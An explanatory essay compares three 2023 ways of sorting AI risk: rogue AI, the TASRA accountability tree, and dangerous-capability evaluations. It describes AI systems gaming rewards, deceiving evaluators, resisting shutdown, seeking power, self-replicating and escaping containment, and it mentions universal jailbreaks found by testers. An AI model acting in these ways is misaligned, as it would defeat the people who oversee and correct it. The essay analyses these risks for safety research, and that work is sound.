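# Rogue AI and two other ways of sorting AI risk in 2023: by accountability and by capability

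## The rogue AI category of 2023 and how to test it against other schemes

A rogue AI is an AI system that pursues goals against human interests and that people cannot steer or stop. Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener both voiced this worry long before the present technology existed. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (2023) formally defined the term in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, a blog post of 22 May. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), a general survey published in June, has a chapter on rogue AIs and lists them as one of four sources of catastrophe, along with malicious use, an AI race and organizational risks.

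Two other schemes appeared in the same weeks. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) sorted large-scale harms by who is accountable for the technology, while *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane and others) proposed sorting AI models by what harm they could do and whether they tend to do it. The three schemes can classify the same event quite differently. Comparing how they classify one set of cases can show what the rogue-AI category leaves out and where it does better than the other two.

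### What a risk taxonomy is for

A risk taxonomy sorts the things that could go wrong into classes. Companies and regulators use one to check that they have forgotten nothing and to decide where each safeguard belongs. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) began a collection of AI risk taxonomies that held 74 schemes and 1,725 entries by its 2026 edition. They found the same word used for different problems. "Privacy", for instance, may refer to a model leaking personal details from its training data or to freedom from government surveillance. A company that read only the labels could guard against leaks and believe it had also dealt with surveillance.

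A taxonomy is exhaustive if every possible case fits somewhere in it, and its classes are mutually exclusive if no case fits in more than one. Slattery and colleagues observed that many AI taxonomies achieve wide coverage by letting risks span several categories, while others keep the list short and leave some risks out. A chain of yes-or-no questions reliably gives both properties, because each case has exactly one answer to each question. Safety engineers do this in a fault tree, which starts from the failure they want to avoid and branches on whether each part of the system worked.

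A taxonomy can be exhaustive without being useful, though. Critch and Russell point out that one could sort disasters by whether they fall on a prime-numbered day of the month. Every disaster would have exactly one place, but nobody would learn anything from the sorting. They count a taxonomy as useful only to the extent that it reveals new risks or suggests helpful interventions.

By that standard, a gap is usually worse than an overlap, because a checklist gives people two chances to notice a case it lists twice and none to notice a case it leaves out. But overlap also causes problems when the class determines the remedy. For malicious use, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend measures such as restricted access to dangerous models and legal liability for developers; for rogue AIs, they want a greater share of technical research. If people can't agree which of the two they are looking at,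 they may choose the wrong remedy.

### Agents, alignment, misuse and structure

An agent acts by itself to pursue a goal, whereas a tool such as a hammer does nothing until someone uses it. The goal may be as narrow as winning a game or as open-ended as making money on the stock market. In May 2023, Bengio judged that the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT had little or no agency. But Auto-GPT had already shown that people could turn such a model into a goal-driven system.

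*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) defines a system as aligned to a party if it pursues the objectives that party intends, and misaligned if it pursues unintended ones. A system that faithfully helps a poisoner is therefore aligned to the poisoner. A perfectly aligned system stays controllable, but alignment is not the same as control, because people might also keep a misaligned system in check with enough safety measures.

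Misuse is harm that people deliberately cause with an AI system, such as forging a video of a politician. Analysts long contrasted it with accidents, in which a system causes harm by behaving in ways nobody intended. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that this pair leaves out structural risk, in which technology changes people's situation so that even competent, well-meaning people make dangerous choices. Their example is the European railway system before the First World War. On one disputed but prominent reading, its interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilize, even though the trains ran as designed and nobody misused them. They suggest that, with an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope had become so steep than what set it off.

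One kind of harm can easily be mistaken for another. Career worries and market competition can lead to what looks like a technical accident. When an Uber self-driving car killed someone in early 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cuts to their unit.

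None of these boundaries is sharp. The forum post *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* acknowledges that the structural class overlaps with misuse and accident, and that it becomes vague if reserved for cases where structural causes are especially important. Negligence is also hard to classify. In the comments on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), one person placed negligent but unintended disasters between the two classes. Rohin Shah replied that people do blame Boeing for the 737 MAX "accidents", whereas "structural" suggests to him that no particular person or organization was in the wrong. The choice of class can therefore imply a judgment about blame, even unintentionally.

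### Bengio's potentially rogue AI

Bengio defines a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could do catastrophic harm to a large part of humanity. A system can meet this definition without having harmed anyone or even having a harmful goal.

His argument that such systems are possible starts from two hypotheses. The first is that brains are biological machines, so a machine could have human-level intelligence. The second is that a computer with human-level learning ability would generally surpass people, because it could copy itself onto other machines, pool what the copies learn, and read the whole internet. Engineers already know how to train goal-directed systems to some level of performance. From these points he draws his first claim, that people could build a superintelligent AI, one smarter than humans across the board, that pursues goals autonomously.

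Bengio's second claim is that any such system is potentially rogue unless its goals guarantee that it will avoid harm to humanity. In his example, an AI instructed to fix climate change designs a virus that kills much of the population, because people are the main obstacle and nobody had defined harm clearly enough. He then concludes, as his third claim, that someone could build a potentially rogue AI as soon as the principles of superintelligence are known.

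He acknowledges the objection that harm is possible but not certain, and that researchers may yet learn to align such systems. He replies that they have not learned to do so yet, and that a large difference in power between an AI and humanity could amplify even a slight misalignment. This is a fair case for caution, though it includes no numerical estimates. If the two hypotheses hold, the argument establishes that harm is possible, which is all the definition requires.

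Bengio thinks a rogue AI would come about fastest if somebody built one on purpose. He imagines a person with the skills and the means, driven by hatred, psychosis or a cult, who gives an AI the explicit goal of destroying humanity. A rogue AI could also arise without such a person. An agent may adopt a harmful subgoal in pursuit of a harmless goal. It may find a way to cheat on the reward that its designers use to train it, and then act mainly to keep that reward coming. Or competition among companies and armies may favour more autonomous systems over successive generations, until survival becomes the dominant goal of one of them.

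The deliberate route makes the rogue AI category very wide. A system that carries out a mass murderer's order exactly is potentially rogue, even though it is aligned with the murderer and, in a sense, under control. Critch and Russell read Bengio's post as an argument about the misalignment of a single advanced system. That reading is correct only if alignment means alignment with humanity at large, as it does in Bengio's second claim, rather than doing what the operator wants.

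Within days, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #8* gave Bengio's sentence as a definition of "rogue AI" but left out the word "potentially". It also listed malicious humans first among the reasons why an AI's goals might conflict with humanity's. Bengio had described what a system might do, but without the qualifier the term sounds like it describes what a system is doing.

### The four-source overview

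Hendrycks and colleagues define rogue AIs more narrowly, as systems that pursue goals against our interests. They call it a loss of control when such a system is more intelligent than people and people cannot steer it. Rogue AI is the last of their four risk categories, each of which has a different kind of cause.

| Category | Kind of cause | A case from the overview |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Intentional | Terrorists use an AI to design a pathogen |
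| AI race | Environmental or structural | Rival armies hand retaliation to automated systems, and a false alarm starts a war |
| Organizational risks | Accidental | A company with a weak safety culture releases a model that helps intruders steal weapons secrets |
| Rogue AIs | Internal | A system passes its safety tests by playing along, then resists shutdown |

"Internal" means that the problem is in the AI itself, in what it has come to pursue and how. The chapter on rogue AIs describes four mechanisms.

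Proxy gaming happens when developers cannot measure what they want, so they reward something measurable instead, and the system finds a way to score well without doing what they want. In 2016, an agent that OpenAI was training on a boat-racing game learned to collect points by hitting the same three targets over and over instead of finishing the race.

Goal drift is a change in an AI's goals over time. Something the AI once pursued as a means may become an end in itself, as money does for some people. Interacting AIs may also develop goals as a group that nobody gave to any of them.

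Power-seeking arises because money, computing power and continued existence are useful for almost any goal. In Stuart Russell's example, even a machine whose only task is to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't fetch the coffee if it's off.

Deception means appearing to do what people want while doing something else. One robot arm learned to place its hand between the camera and a ball, so that it seemed to have grasped the ball. A larger-scale form is the "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well until people are no longer watching it or can no longer stop it.

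The internal cause is the hardest of the four to isolate, partly because people choose the proxy that a system games. The argument for the fourth category also relies partly on competitive pressure, which belongs to the second. In Hendrycks and colleagues' summary of their case for worrying about power-seeking, the first premise is that there will be strong incentives to build powerful agents, and the second is partly that imperfectly controlled agents will still be attractive to deploy under competitive pressure. Only the third premise is about what the agents do.

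### "Rogue" outside its category

The overview discusses rogue AIs in its chapter on malicious use as well as in the chapter named after them. The malicious-use chapter states that "malicious actors could intentionally create rogue AIs", and gives ChaosGPT, an agent instructed to destroy humanity, as an early warning. The cause there is a person's intention, so the case belongs to malicious use under the overview's own scheme, even though the overview calls the resulting system a rogue AI. The rogue-AI chapter also has a passage on bad actors who might build power-seeking systems.

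The chapters on rogue AI and the AI race by Hendrycks and colleagues also contain very similar stories. In the rogue-AI chapter, they write that AIs need not struggle for power at all, because people might gradually cede control to groups of AIs that start to behave in unintended ways only years or decades later. In the AI-race chapter, companies automate one task after another to keep up with their rivals, until an ecosystem of AIs runs the economy and people can no longer take back control. In both stories, people give power away bit by bit, and the AIs end up pursuing their own goals at human expense.

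The overview does discuss connections among the four sources. For example, a race can lead a company to skimp on security, and a leaked model can then reach a criminal. In that case one source sets off another, which is compatible with four separate classes. A gradual handover, however, appears in two chapters, so a single case falls into two classes. The most charitable reading is probably that the overview uses "rogue" in two senses. As a category, it means a source of risk, the difficulty of controlling what an AI pursues. Elsewhere it means the result, a dangerous system on the loose, which any of the four sources can produce.

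Later writers have separated these cases, mostly under the name "loss of control". Uuk and colleagues, drawing on the International AI Safety Report, distinguish passive loss of control, in which people delegate decisions until oversight is no longer practical, from active loss of control, in which systems work against oversight. They also separate cases that humans intend from those they don't, and study only active, unintended cases. These are roughly the overview's category without the deliberately created rogue AIs and the gradual handover of decisions.

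The newer term, "loss of control", has not settled what the category covers. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes two official definitions. In the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, humans lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down "a model". In the International AI Safety Report, "one or more" systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. The second definition clearly covers a group of AIs, but it excludes a mass murderer's obedient weapon, which Bengio's definition includes, because somebody controls that weapon. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reviewed such definitions and found too little agreement among them to give policymakers a usable one.

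### The test

A fair test has to keep two kinds of miss apart. Hendrycks and colleagues never offered the rogue-AI category as a complete account of AI risk; they put three others beside it. So each case raises three questions:

1. Does the case fit the rogue-AI category? That is, does a system pursue a goal against people's interests, and have people lost the ability to steer or stop it?
2. If it does not, does it belong under malicious use, the AI race or organizational risks?
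3. Where do the other two schemes put it: whom does TASRA make accountable, and which capability or tendency would an evaluation have had to look for?

If a case falls outside the rogue-AI category but inside another chapter of the overview, the fault is small and mostly affects people who use "rogue AI" to mean AI risk in general. A case that fits none of the four chapters is a much more serious fault, because the overview would give readers neither a warning nor a remedy. Cases that Bengio's wider definition classifies differently are also worth noting, since the two definitions go by nearly the same name.

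The Uber crash shows how the first two questions work. It is not a rogue-AI case, because the car was not pursuing a goal against human interests and its engineers, who had switched off a brake, had no trouble controlling the project. The overview as a whole still covers the crash, and the only real doubt is which of two chapters it belongs in. It fits organizational risks well, but it also fits the AI race if one gives more weight to the engineers' fear of competitors.

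Most real cases, like this one, are far below catastrophic scale. Bengio's definition, taken literally, would exclude them all because it requires the capacity to harm a large fraction of humanity. They can still serve as small instances of a kind, and Hendrycks and colleagues use them this way to describe how small examples of each risk might escalate. The boat in the racing game meets half of the overview's definition, since it pursued a goal that its designers did not want but the designers could switch it off at any time. It counts as a small instance of a rogue AI because the same behaviour would meet the whole definition if people could not stop the system and more than a game was at stake. The boat gives almost no evidence of how likely such a system is.

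## Sorting by who is accountable: the TASRA decision tree

Critch and Russell, both at the University of California, Berkeley, classify AI harms such as the Uber crash by who should answer for them rather than by what the machine did. When Critch announced their paper on 13 June 2023, he described it as partly a response to calls for more detailed accounts of how AI could go wrong, such as those in a recent exchange between Bengio and the computer scientist Andrew Ng. He also hoped to persuade people outside his own online community that "logically exhaustive arguments" are a good way to find risks.

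### Five questions and six types

The tree starts with an AI technology that has caused harm on the scale of a whole society. Harm to individuals counts too if it is widespread enough. Five yes-or-no questions then lead to six types of harm.

If no unified group, such as a company, a military or a social movement, is primarily accountable for creating the technology, the harm is Type 1, diffusion of responsibility. Critch and Russell's real-world example is the "flash crash" of 2010, in which trading programs from many firms together sent US share prices plunging within minutes.

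If there is such a group, the next question is whether it expected the technology to have a major impact on society. If it did not, the risk is Type 2, "bigger than expected". Examples are a laboratory leak and an open-source product that proves surprisingly addictive.

A harm is Type 3, "worse than expected", if the creators expected a major impact but not a substantial risk to society. This type includes large, well-intentioned projects that go wrong, such as a popular product that creates problems for everyone and partly solves them only for its users.

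The fourth question is whether the creators intended the AI to harm anyone. If they expected a substantial risk but meant no harm, the case is Type 4, willful indifference. Critch and Russell have in mind creators who pursue profit or influence and allow pollution, misinformation or mental illness as side effects.

If the creators did intend harm, the last question is whether they were acting for a government. Harm by criminals and other private groups is Type 5, and harm by states is Type 6.

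| Type | Answers that lead to it | What Critch and Russell propose |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Diffusion of responsibility | No unified creators | Regulation of algorithms like that of food and drugs, and a body that watches how they interact worldwide |
| 2. Bigger than expected | Unified creators who expected no major impact | Professional standards, and systems that predict and limit their own impact |
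| 3. Worse than expected | They expected a major impact but no substantial risk | Ways to make systems benefit people, which is different from getting people to use them |
| 4. Willful indifference | They expected a substantial risk but intended no harm | Outside audits, industry norms, and systems whose decisions people can interpret |
| 5. Criminal weaponization | They intended harm and were not state actors | Technical barriers against altering a system for harmful purposes |
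| 6. State weaponization | They intended harm and were state actors | AI tools for mediating disputes and sharing control of powerful systems |

### Why every case has a place

The tree takes its form from the fault tree, an engineering method that dates back at least to a 1961 study of launch-control safety at Bell Labs. Critch and Russell ask about people instead of machine parts, but each question still has a branch for yes and a branch for no, so every case ends at one of the tree's leaves.

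An arbitrary sorting, such as by whether a risk arises on a prime-numbered day, would pass the same test, so the case for this tree depends on the questions it uses. Critch and Russell argue that it helps to know whose actions led to a risk, and whether those people acted together and deliberately, because the answers can help people decide where to look for problems and which policies might work.

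The order of the questions matters. Five yes-or-no questions could in principle separate 32 combinations of answers, but this tree has only six outcomes, because one answer to each of the first four questions settles the type immediately. A case in Type 1 therefore never reaches the question of intent. Suppose several unconnected gangs each released a malicious program, and the programs did serious damage only in combination. This would count as diffusion of responsibility, although everybody involved meant harm. Critch and Russell call Type 1 a "hedge" in case the other five types are not exhaustive, so some of the cases it covers are bound to seem out of place.

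The guarantee also depends on the questions having clear answers. It isn't obvious what a company expects if its safety staff fear a disaster and its chief executive doesn't. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) addresses this problem in an earlier decision tree. It suggests that if developers are too poorly coordinated to have a clear view of what they are building, their case may fit better under uncoordinated development, the forerunner of Type 1. TASRA doesn't include this suggestion.

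### The quarrel with two earlier accounts

Critch and Russell argue against the common assumption that large-scale harm must come from a single misaligned system. They call Bengio's post on rogue AIs a "clear and concise logical argument" for that danger and do not dispute it, but they object that most research stops there. They argue that misinformation, racism and election interference all affect a civilization's ability to function and survive, and that these harms can arise from several systems interacting or from misuse of systems that are otherwise aligned. In a 2019 book, Russell himself had used one human and one machine as a model of humanity and all its machines, a view he and Critch call "not enough".

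TASRA differs from Bengio on misuse less than it seems to, because his definition of rogue AI includes cases where a murderer gives an AI its goal. The two do differ on interacting systems. Bengio mentions competition among companies and armies, but he still describes the danger as an AI whose dominant goal is its own survival.

The second target is an older taxonomy, Yampolskiy's (2015) *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, which sorts AI systems by how they become dangerous. Its grid has eight pathways, each combining a stage (before or after deployment) with a cause (on purpose, by mistake, from the environment, or "independently", meaning through changes the system makes to itself). For example, a programmer sabotaging the software during development is an on-purpose cause before deployment, while a cosmic ray flipping the one bit that kept a running system friendly is an environmental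 cause after deployment.

Critch and Russell call this grid useful but non-exhaustive because it presumes that a system's creators have a unified intention. When several systems built for different purposes interact, there may be no such intention. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), a review of methods from other safety-critical industries, describes TASRA as building on Yampolskiy by including diffuse responsibility among several actors.

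The charge is only partly fair. Yampolskiy does sort systems one at a time, and he spends only one sentence on groups of AIs, noting that they may become dangerous together even if each is safe alone. But his "environment" class is openly miscellaneous, so it's hard to prove that any case would be left out. Slattery and colleagues chose the grid as the starting point for their own causal taxonomy partly because they found it comprehensive. Overlap between the classes is a clearer weakness. Yampolskiy admits that most of his problems could appear in several classes and that he put each where it seemed most likely.

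Critch and Russell's summary of the grid also leaves out the "independently" column, mentioning only risks that arise intentionally, by mistake or from the environment. Yampolskiy uses that column for an AI that improves itself until it pursues its own goals, and for one that passes every test for years while waiting to take over. It is the column closest to rogue AI, and TASRA has no counterpart to it.

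### When one developer's system escapes

Suppose a company trains a system that copies itself onto outside computers, pursues a goal nobody gave it, and defeats every attempt to shut it down. Hendrycks and colleagues would readily call this a rogue AI. TASRA's first question is easy to answer, since one company plainly created the system. The answer to every later question depends on what the people at that company thought beforehand.

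If the company took the system for a minor research prototype, the harm is Type 2. Critch and Russell mention containment failures under this type and compare the possible results to Chernobyl. If the company expected great benefits and no serious danger, the harm is Type 3. If it expected a substantial risk and went ahead, the harm is Type 4. If it built the system as a weapon, the harm is Type 5, or Type 6 if it was working for a state.

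The same software, behaving the same way, can therefore end up in any of five leaves. A rogue AI is defined by people's inability to steer or stop it, but no branch of the tree depends on that.

TASRA does discuss the mechanisms behind such an escape, mostly under Type 3. A system that learns from users' feedback may learn to trick them into thinking it is more helpful than it is. If its reward rises with how much people use it, it may create new problems for them so that they rely on it more, which Critch and Russell call racketeering. Such a system also has a reason to avoid being switched off, like Russell's coffee-fetching machine. One partial remedy is an "assistance game", in which the system tries to serve a person's preferences but starts out uncertain what they are and learns about them from the person's behaviour. Deceiving the person would then make the system's own information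 less reliable. Critch and Russell acknowledge that this approach can still fail if the designers set up the game wrongly, and that the simplest version does not deal with technology that changes people's preferences.

Spreading one kind of event over five leaves is defensible, because a company that never tested its prototype and a company that ignored its own test results probably need different rules, even if their systems escape by the same route. But for the engineers who have to prevent the escape, the tree separates problems that belong together, because every case requires much the same things, such as a secure container and a working off switch.

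### The developer who expects risk and takes care

In May 2023, leading AI scientists and executives signed a Center for AI Safety statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Critch and Russell open their paper with this statement, but their decision tree leads to a harsh judgment of the signatories.

Suppose a laboratory head signed a public warning that AI might cause extinction, and her company then builds an advanced system that causes a disaster despite careful safeguards. The decision tree classifies this as willful indifference because the company is a unified creator, it expected a major impact, its head had warned of the danger, and nobody intended harm. The safeguards don't change the result, since none of the five questions is about precautions. The company falls in the same category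 as the fictional X-corp, whose managers never find a convenient time to act on their employees' concerns about a profitable product.

She could reply that she signed a statement about AI in general, while the third question is about a particular technology. She may have judged that her own system, with its safeguards, posed no substantial risk, in which case the disaster would be Type 3. This reply is fair and probably holds for many signatories. It doesn't hold for someone who believes her own system has a small chance of killing everyone, which is surely a substantial risk, and builds it anyway, perhaps because she expects a less careful rival to build one otherwise.

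A defender of the tree could also say that the label is harsher than the test. The third question is about risk, but the diagram marks a yes with the words "harm anticipated". A surgeon anticipates some risk in every operation without anticipating harm. Bengio's blog post of June 2023, *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, gives the first atomic bomb test as an example of people taking an excessively serious risk. The test went ahead in 1945 despite uncertainty about whether a chain reaction might ignite the atmosphere. The risk may well have been excessive, but "indifferent" is an odd word for people who had worried about it in advance. If Critch and Russell renamed Type 4 "risk knowingly accepted", it would cover both careful and careless people. Their main remedy, an outside audit, suits both, because a company that claims to be careful should be able to show it.

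A new name would not be enough, though, because the scheme is about accountability, and both ordinary judgment and negligence law distinguish between someone who took reasonable care and someone who took none. The tree also gives companies a reason not to look for dangers. A company that never looks can honestly say it expected none, which leads to the milder-sounding Types 2 and 3, while a company that tests its system, finds reasons to worry and publishes them is in Type 4. Outsiders would also struggle to check what a company expected. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI, notes that users' intent is often hard to discern and may shift over time, and creators' expectations are probably no easier to establish.

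The choice of class also matters in practice. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) warns that misclassified harms can lead to responses on the wrong scale. A regulator who mistakes a containment failure for indifference might punish the managers without fixing the containment.

Critch had already published part of a solution. The 2020 tree in *ARCHES* covers a narrower danger, AI that transforms the world in ways humanity can neither stop nor survive, and has four questions:

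1. Was a single team primarily responsible for the technology?
2. Did the team recognise that its impact would be unstoppable?
3. Did the team recognise that it was misaligned?
4. Did the team permit its deployment?

If the first three answers are yes and the last is no, the case is "involuntary deployment". The tree's example is very close to the careful developer. A well-meaning team suspects that its system is unstoppable and misaligned, and runs experiments to learn more about the danger, but the security measures fail. Someone on the team may release the system by accident, or hackers or soldiers may take it. Or a running copy may adopt its own deployment as a goal and find a way out without permission. That last case is a rogue AI in the strict sense. It has a named place in Critch's tree but not in TASRA, which came three years later.

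Adding the fourth question to TASRA would cover the laboratory whose experiment escapes, but not a company that deliberately releases a product it believes to be slightly dangerous, since that company did permit the release. The 2020 tree also handles such a company poorly. Its class for voluntary deployment gives indifference, malice and moral confusion as examples, and none of these describes someone who carefully weighs a risk and accepts it. To cover that case, the tree needs a question about whether the creators took the precautions one could reasonably demand of them. Such a question has no clear-cut answer, which may be why neither tree includes it.

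### Harm done with someone else's model

All five of TASRA's questions are about the creators of a technology. Suppose a fraudster uses a company's general-purpose model to run an enormous scam. If "creators" means the company, the creators did not intend harm, and the case falls under Type 2, 3 or 4 depending on what the company foresaw. The diagram supports this reading, because it lists an "unexpected repurposing of a research prototype" under Type 2. Yet Critch and Russell also discuss repurposing under Type 5, where they imagine someone adapting a delivery-drone algorithm to carry explosives, or changing the goal of a therapy program so that it inflicts trauma. Repurposing therefore appears under two types that are supposed to be mutually exclusive.

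A natural fix is to treat anyone who alters a system as the creator of a new one. The person who turns a delivery drone into a bomb has then created a system intended to do harm, so Type 5 fits. This works less well for the fraudster, who only typed requests into someone else's model. "Creators" could also include everyone whose actions led to the harm, which is close to how Critch and Russell describe their subject in their abstract. But then both the company and the fraudster would count as creators, and since they are hardly a unified group, the case would fall into Type 1.

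Long supply chains also put more cases into Type 1. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes firms that license the core of their AI product from another company. An update to the underlying model can introduce new errors without the firm's knowledge, and the firm may be unable to reverse them. Each participant can then plausibly blame another. *No One to Blame* (2026) adds the case of AI agents that start their own sub-agents, which makes the chain of accountability even longer and less stable. If Type 1 includes all such cases, it covers ordinary products as well as unusual events like market crashes.

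Yampolskiy's grid works better here because it separates a system's condition at release from what somebody did to it later. He places a safe AI that receives harmful orders under "on purpose, after deployment". The same class includes a medical system that hackers corrupt so that it tries to maximize cancer cases instead of curing them.

Bengio's scheme also avoids the problem, because he asks who gives the instructions. In a poll in his FAQ, he invites experts to estimate the chance that someone will intentionally instruct a superhuman AI to do something catastrophic (P<sub>B</sub>), and the chance that someone will instruct one in a way that makes it dangerously misaligned (P<sub>C</sub>). He combines them as 1 − (1 − P<sub>B</sub>)(1 − P<sub>C</sub>), which is the chance that at least one of the two happens if they are independent. With invented values of 30% for P<sub>B</sub> and 40%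 for P<sub>C</sub>, the result is 58%. The calculation doesn't depend on who built the AI. Bengio combines the two cases because either could cause the same disaster, whereas Critch and Russell separate deliberate from accidental harm because different people are at fault.

The tree defines Type 5 by the creators' intention to do harm, but the remedy Critch and Russell propose for it gives the work to an innocent developer. In their example, developers want to publish a program that describes any picture. They do not want strangers to use it to study or target individuals, so they add a filter that rejects pictures of people. A hacker could take the program apart and run the describing part without the filter. Critch and Russell sensibly suggest scrambling the combined program so that it gives the same outputs but nobody can easily dismantle it. They note that the cryptographic methods with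 the best theoretical foundations were still too inefficient for practical use.

### The people a rule could reach

The benefit of the scheme's attention to creators is clearest in two of its own stories. In one, under Type 3, a company's email assistant learns to make users anxious about one another, because anxious users accept more of its suggestions. In the other, X-corp's automated product testing learns to make users cause problems for each other that only X-corp's tools can solve. The two systems behave in much the same way, so sorting by behaviour would put them together. But the first company didn't know what its assistant was doing, and better measurement, such as asking users how they felt, might have been enough. X-corp's employees noticed the problem and got an outside audit, which failed because nobody could interpret the system and no law required it to be interpretable. The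 remedy in X-corp's case has to include an enforceable rule.

A law can require a developer to keep records, submit to audits or limit a release, but it cannot regulate a tendency such as goal drift. TASRA leads fairly directly to the developer responsible. It also shows where no one is accountable, so that legislators would first have to create an institution to provide oversight. Even its technical proposals are directed at someone specific. If a chatbot sends one person to Central Park for lunch, that person gets a pleasant walk, but a million copies giving the same advice would badly overcrowd the park. Critch and Russell conclude that each copy needs at least a rough estimate of how many others are running, and only the developer can build that in.

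Published criticism of TASRA itself is hard to find. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) criticizes the wider field for lacking concrete, step-by-step accounts of how AI systems could get from their current capabilities to a catastrophic threat. This criticism applies only partly to TASRA, since Critch and Russell break their longest story, about an economy of fully automated companies, into four stages. But they invented the stories and don't estimate how likely they are.

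It is also unclear whether Bengio adopted the scheme. His FAQ of 24 June 2023 refers readers to "a detailed ontology of catastrophic scenarios" in a recent paper that he does not name. This could be TASRA, which Critch had announced eleven days earlier and whose tree could fairly be called an ontology. But it could also be the overview by Hendrycks and colleagues, which appeared the same month and has "catastrophic" in its title, so the remark is not evidence that Bengio endorsed TASRA.

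### Near misses and dangers that have not yet caused harm

The tree begins with harm that an AI technology has already caused, so strictly speaking it does not cover a system that almost escaped, or one that could kill millions but has so far caused no harm. Bengio's definition of a potentially rogue AI covers both, because it concerns what a system could do.

Engineers draw fault trees before any accident has happened, and Critch and Russell use their tree in a similar way, with mostly fictional cases set in the future. An analyst can also apply the tree to a near miss by imagining that the last safeguard had failed and answering the questions from there. A company whose experimental system nearly escaped could learn whether it had been heading for "bigger than expected" or "willful indifference".

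This makes it possible to sort near misses and latent dangers, but not to rank them. One can imagine a disaster for any technology, however harmless, and ask what its creators expected, so the tree classifies a spelling checker as easily as a system that designs viruses. A regulator with a hundred models to inspect would learn who would be accountable for each, but she would also need to know what the models can do to decide which to inspect first.

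## Sorting by what a model can do: evaluations for extreme risk

A regulator deciding which of a hundred models to inspect first needs tests of the models themselves. One of the earliest took place shortly before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. The evaluations team at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested whether GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude could spread without human help. The team, now called METR, published a note about both tests on 17 March.

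### The 2023 test of GPT-4

The team tested whether models could acquire resources such as money and computing power, copy themselves, and adapt to new obstacles. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) calls this ability "autonomous replication and adaptation". A language model by itself only produces text, so the testers built agents, programs that let a model use tools and act on the results. In the team's first public report on these evaluations, four agents attempted 12 tasks and completed only the easiest. On this evidence, neither model was close to spreading by itself.

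Such a failure is reassuring about the agents tested, but much less so about their successors. Kinniment and colleagues acknowledged that their results could not rule out the ability in near-future models. *ARC Evals new report* presented the work as a pilot study for the tests that safe development would require.

The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes a similar test that OpenAI ran on a later model, GPT-4o. In the main task, the model had access to a cloud computing account, where it had to install an open-source language model and make it available to other programs. Other tasks were easier versions with hints. GPT-4o succeeded in none of 100 trials, although it usually managed individual steps such as logging into a virtual machine. An automatic grader can make a model look more dangerous than it is. GPT-4o passed the grader in a few trials, but people who checked the work found that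 it had failed. For example, it had started a web server of the right form but never connected the language model to it.

### Two questions and nine capabilities

In May 2023, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, proposed making tests like these a routine part of AI development. The 21 authors included researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as Bengio. They wanted developers to answer two questions about any model at the frontier of AI research:

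1. To what extent is the model capable of causing extreme harm?
2. To what extent does it have the propensity to cause extreme harm?

"Model evaluation for extreme risks" counts harm as extreme if it kills tens of thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of economic or environmental damage. It also counts severe disruption of the social and political order, such as the outbreak of a war between states.

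To answer the first question, a developer tests for dangerous capabilities. Shevlane and colleagues list nine, and say that the list is incomplete.

| Capability | What a model with this capability can do |
|---|---|
| Cyber-offence | Find and exploit flaws in computer systems while avoiding detection |
| Deception | Make people believe false statements and keep track of what to withhold |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Change people's beliefs and get them to do things they otherwise would not |
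| Political strategy | Plan how somebody could gain and use political influence |
| Weapons acquisition | Gain access to existing weapons or help to build new ones |
| Long-horizon planning | Make plans with many interdependent steps and adapt them when something goes wrong |
| AI development | Build new AI systems, including dangerous ones, or improve existing ones |
| Situational awareness | Tell whether it is in training, under test or in use, and know facts about itself |
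| Self-proliferation | Break out of its local environment, earn money and run other AI systems on computers it pays for |

The test of GPT-4 concerned the last of these. To test for manipulation, Google DeepMind was developing a game in which a model must get an unsuspecting person to say a particular word. Shevlane and colleagues expect the worst cases to combine several capabilities, and note that a user, a hired worker or another AI system can sometimes supply a missing one. For instance, a model that cannot earn money can still do harm if its user is rich.

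"Model evaluation for extreme risks" proposes that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming misuse or misalignment. Under this rule, a model that could design a deadly pathogen is highly dangerous even if it has refused every harmful request so far, because the evaluator assumes that somebody will get past the refusals or that the model's own behaviour will change.

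The assumption of misuse has held up fairly well. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, tests the safeguards of leading models by attacking them. By late 2025 it had found a "universal jailbreak", a method that makes a model comply with many kinds of harmful request, for every system it had tested. Jailbreaks were getting harder to find, at least for biological misuse. Finding one took an expert 10 minutes for one system and more than seven hours for another released six months later.

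The second question matters most once a model is found to be highly dangerous. Shevlane and colleagues say that to deploy such a model, a developer needs very strong controls against misuse and very strong assurance that the model will behave as intended. To provide this assurance, testers check whether the model pursues long-term goals that nobody gave it, seeks power, resists shutdown, or can be drawn into colluding with other AI systems against people. They also check whether it resists malicious users.

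This last check gives "alignment" an unusual meaning. The model that faithfully helps the poisoner fails its alignment evaluation here, although Uuk and colleagues would call it aligned to the poisoner. The second question therefore covers models that are too obedient as well as models that disobey.

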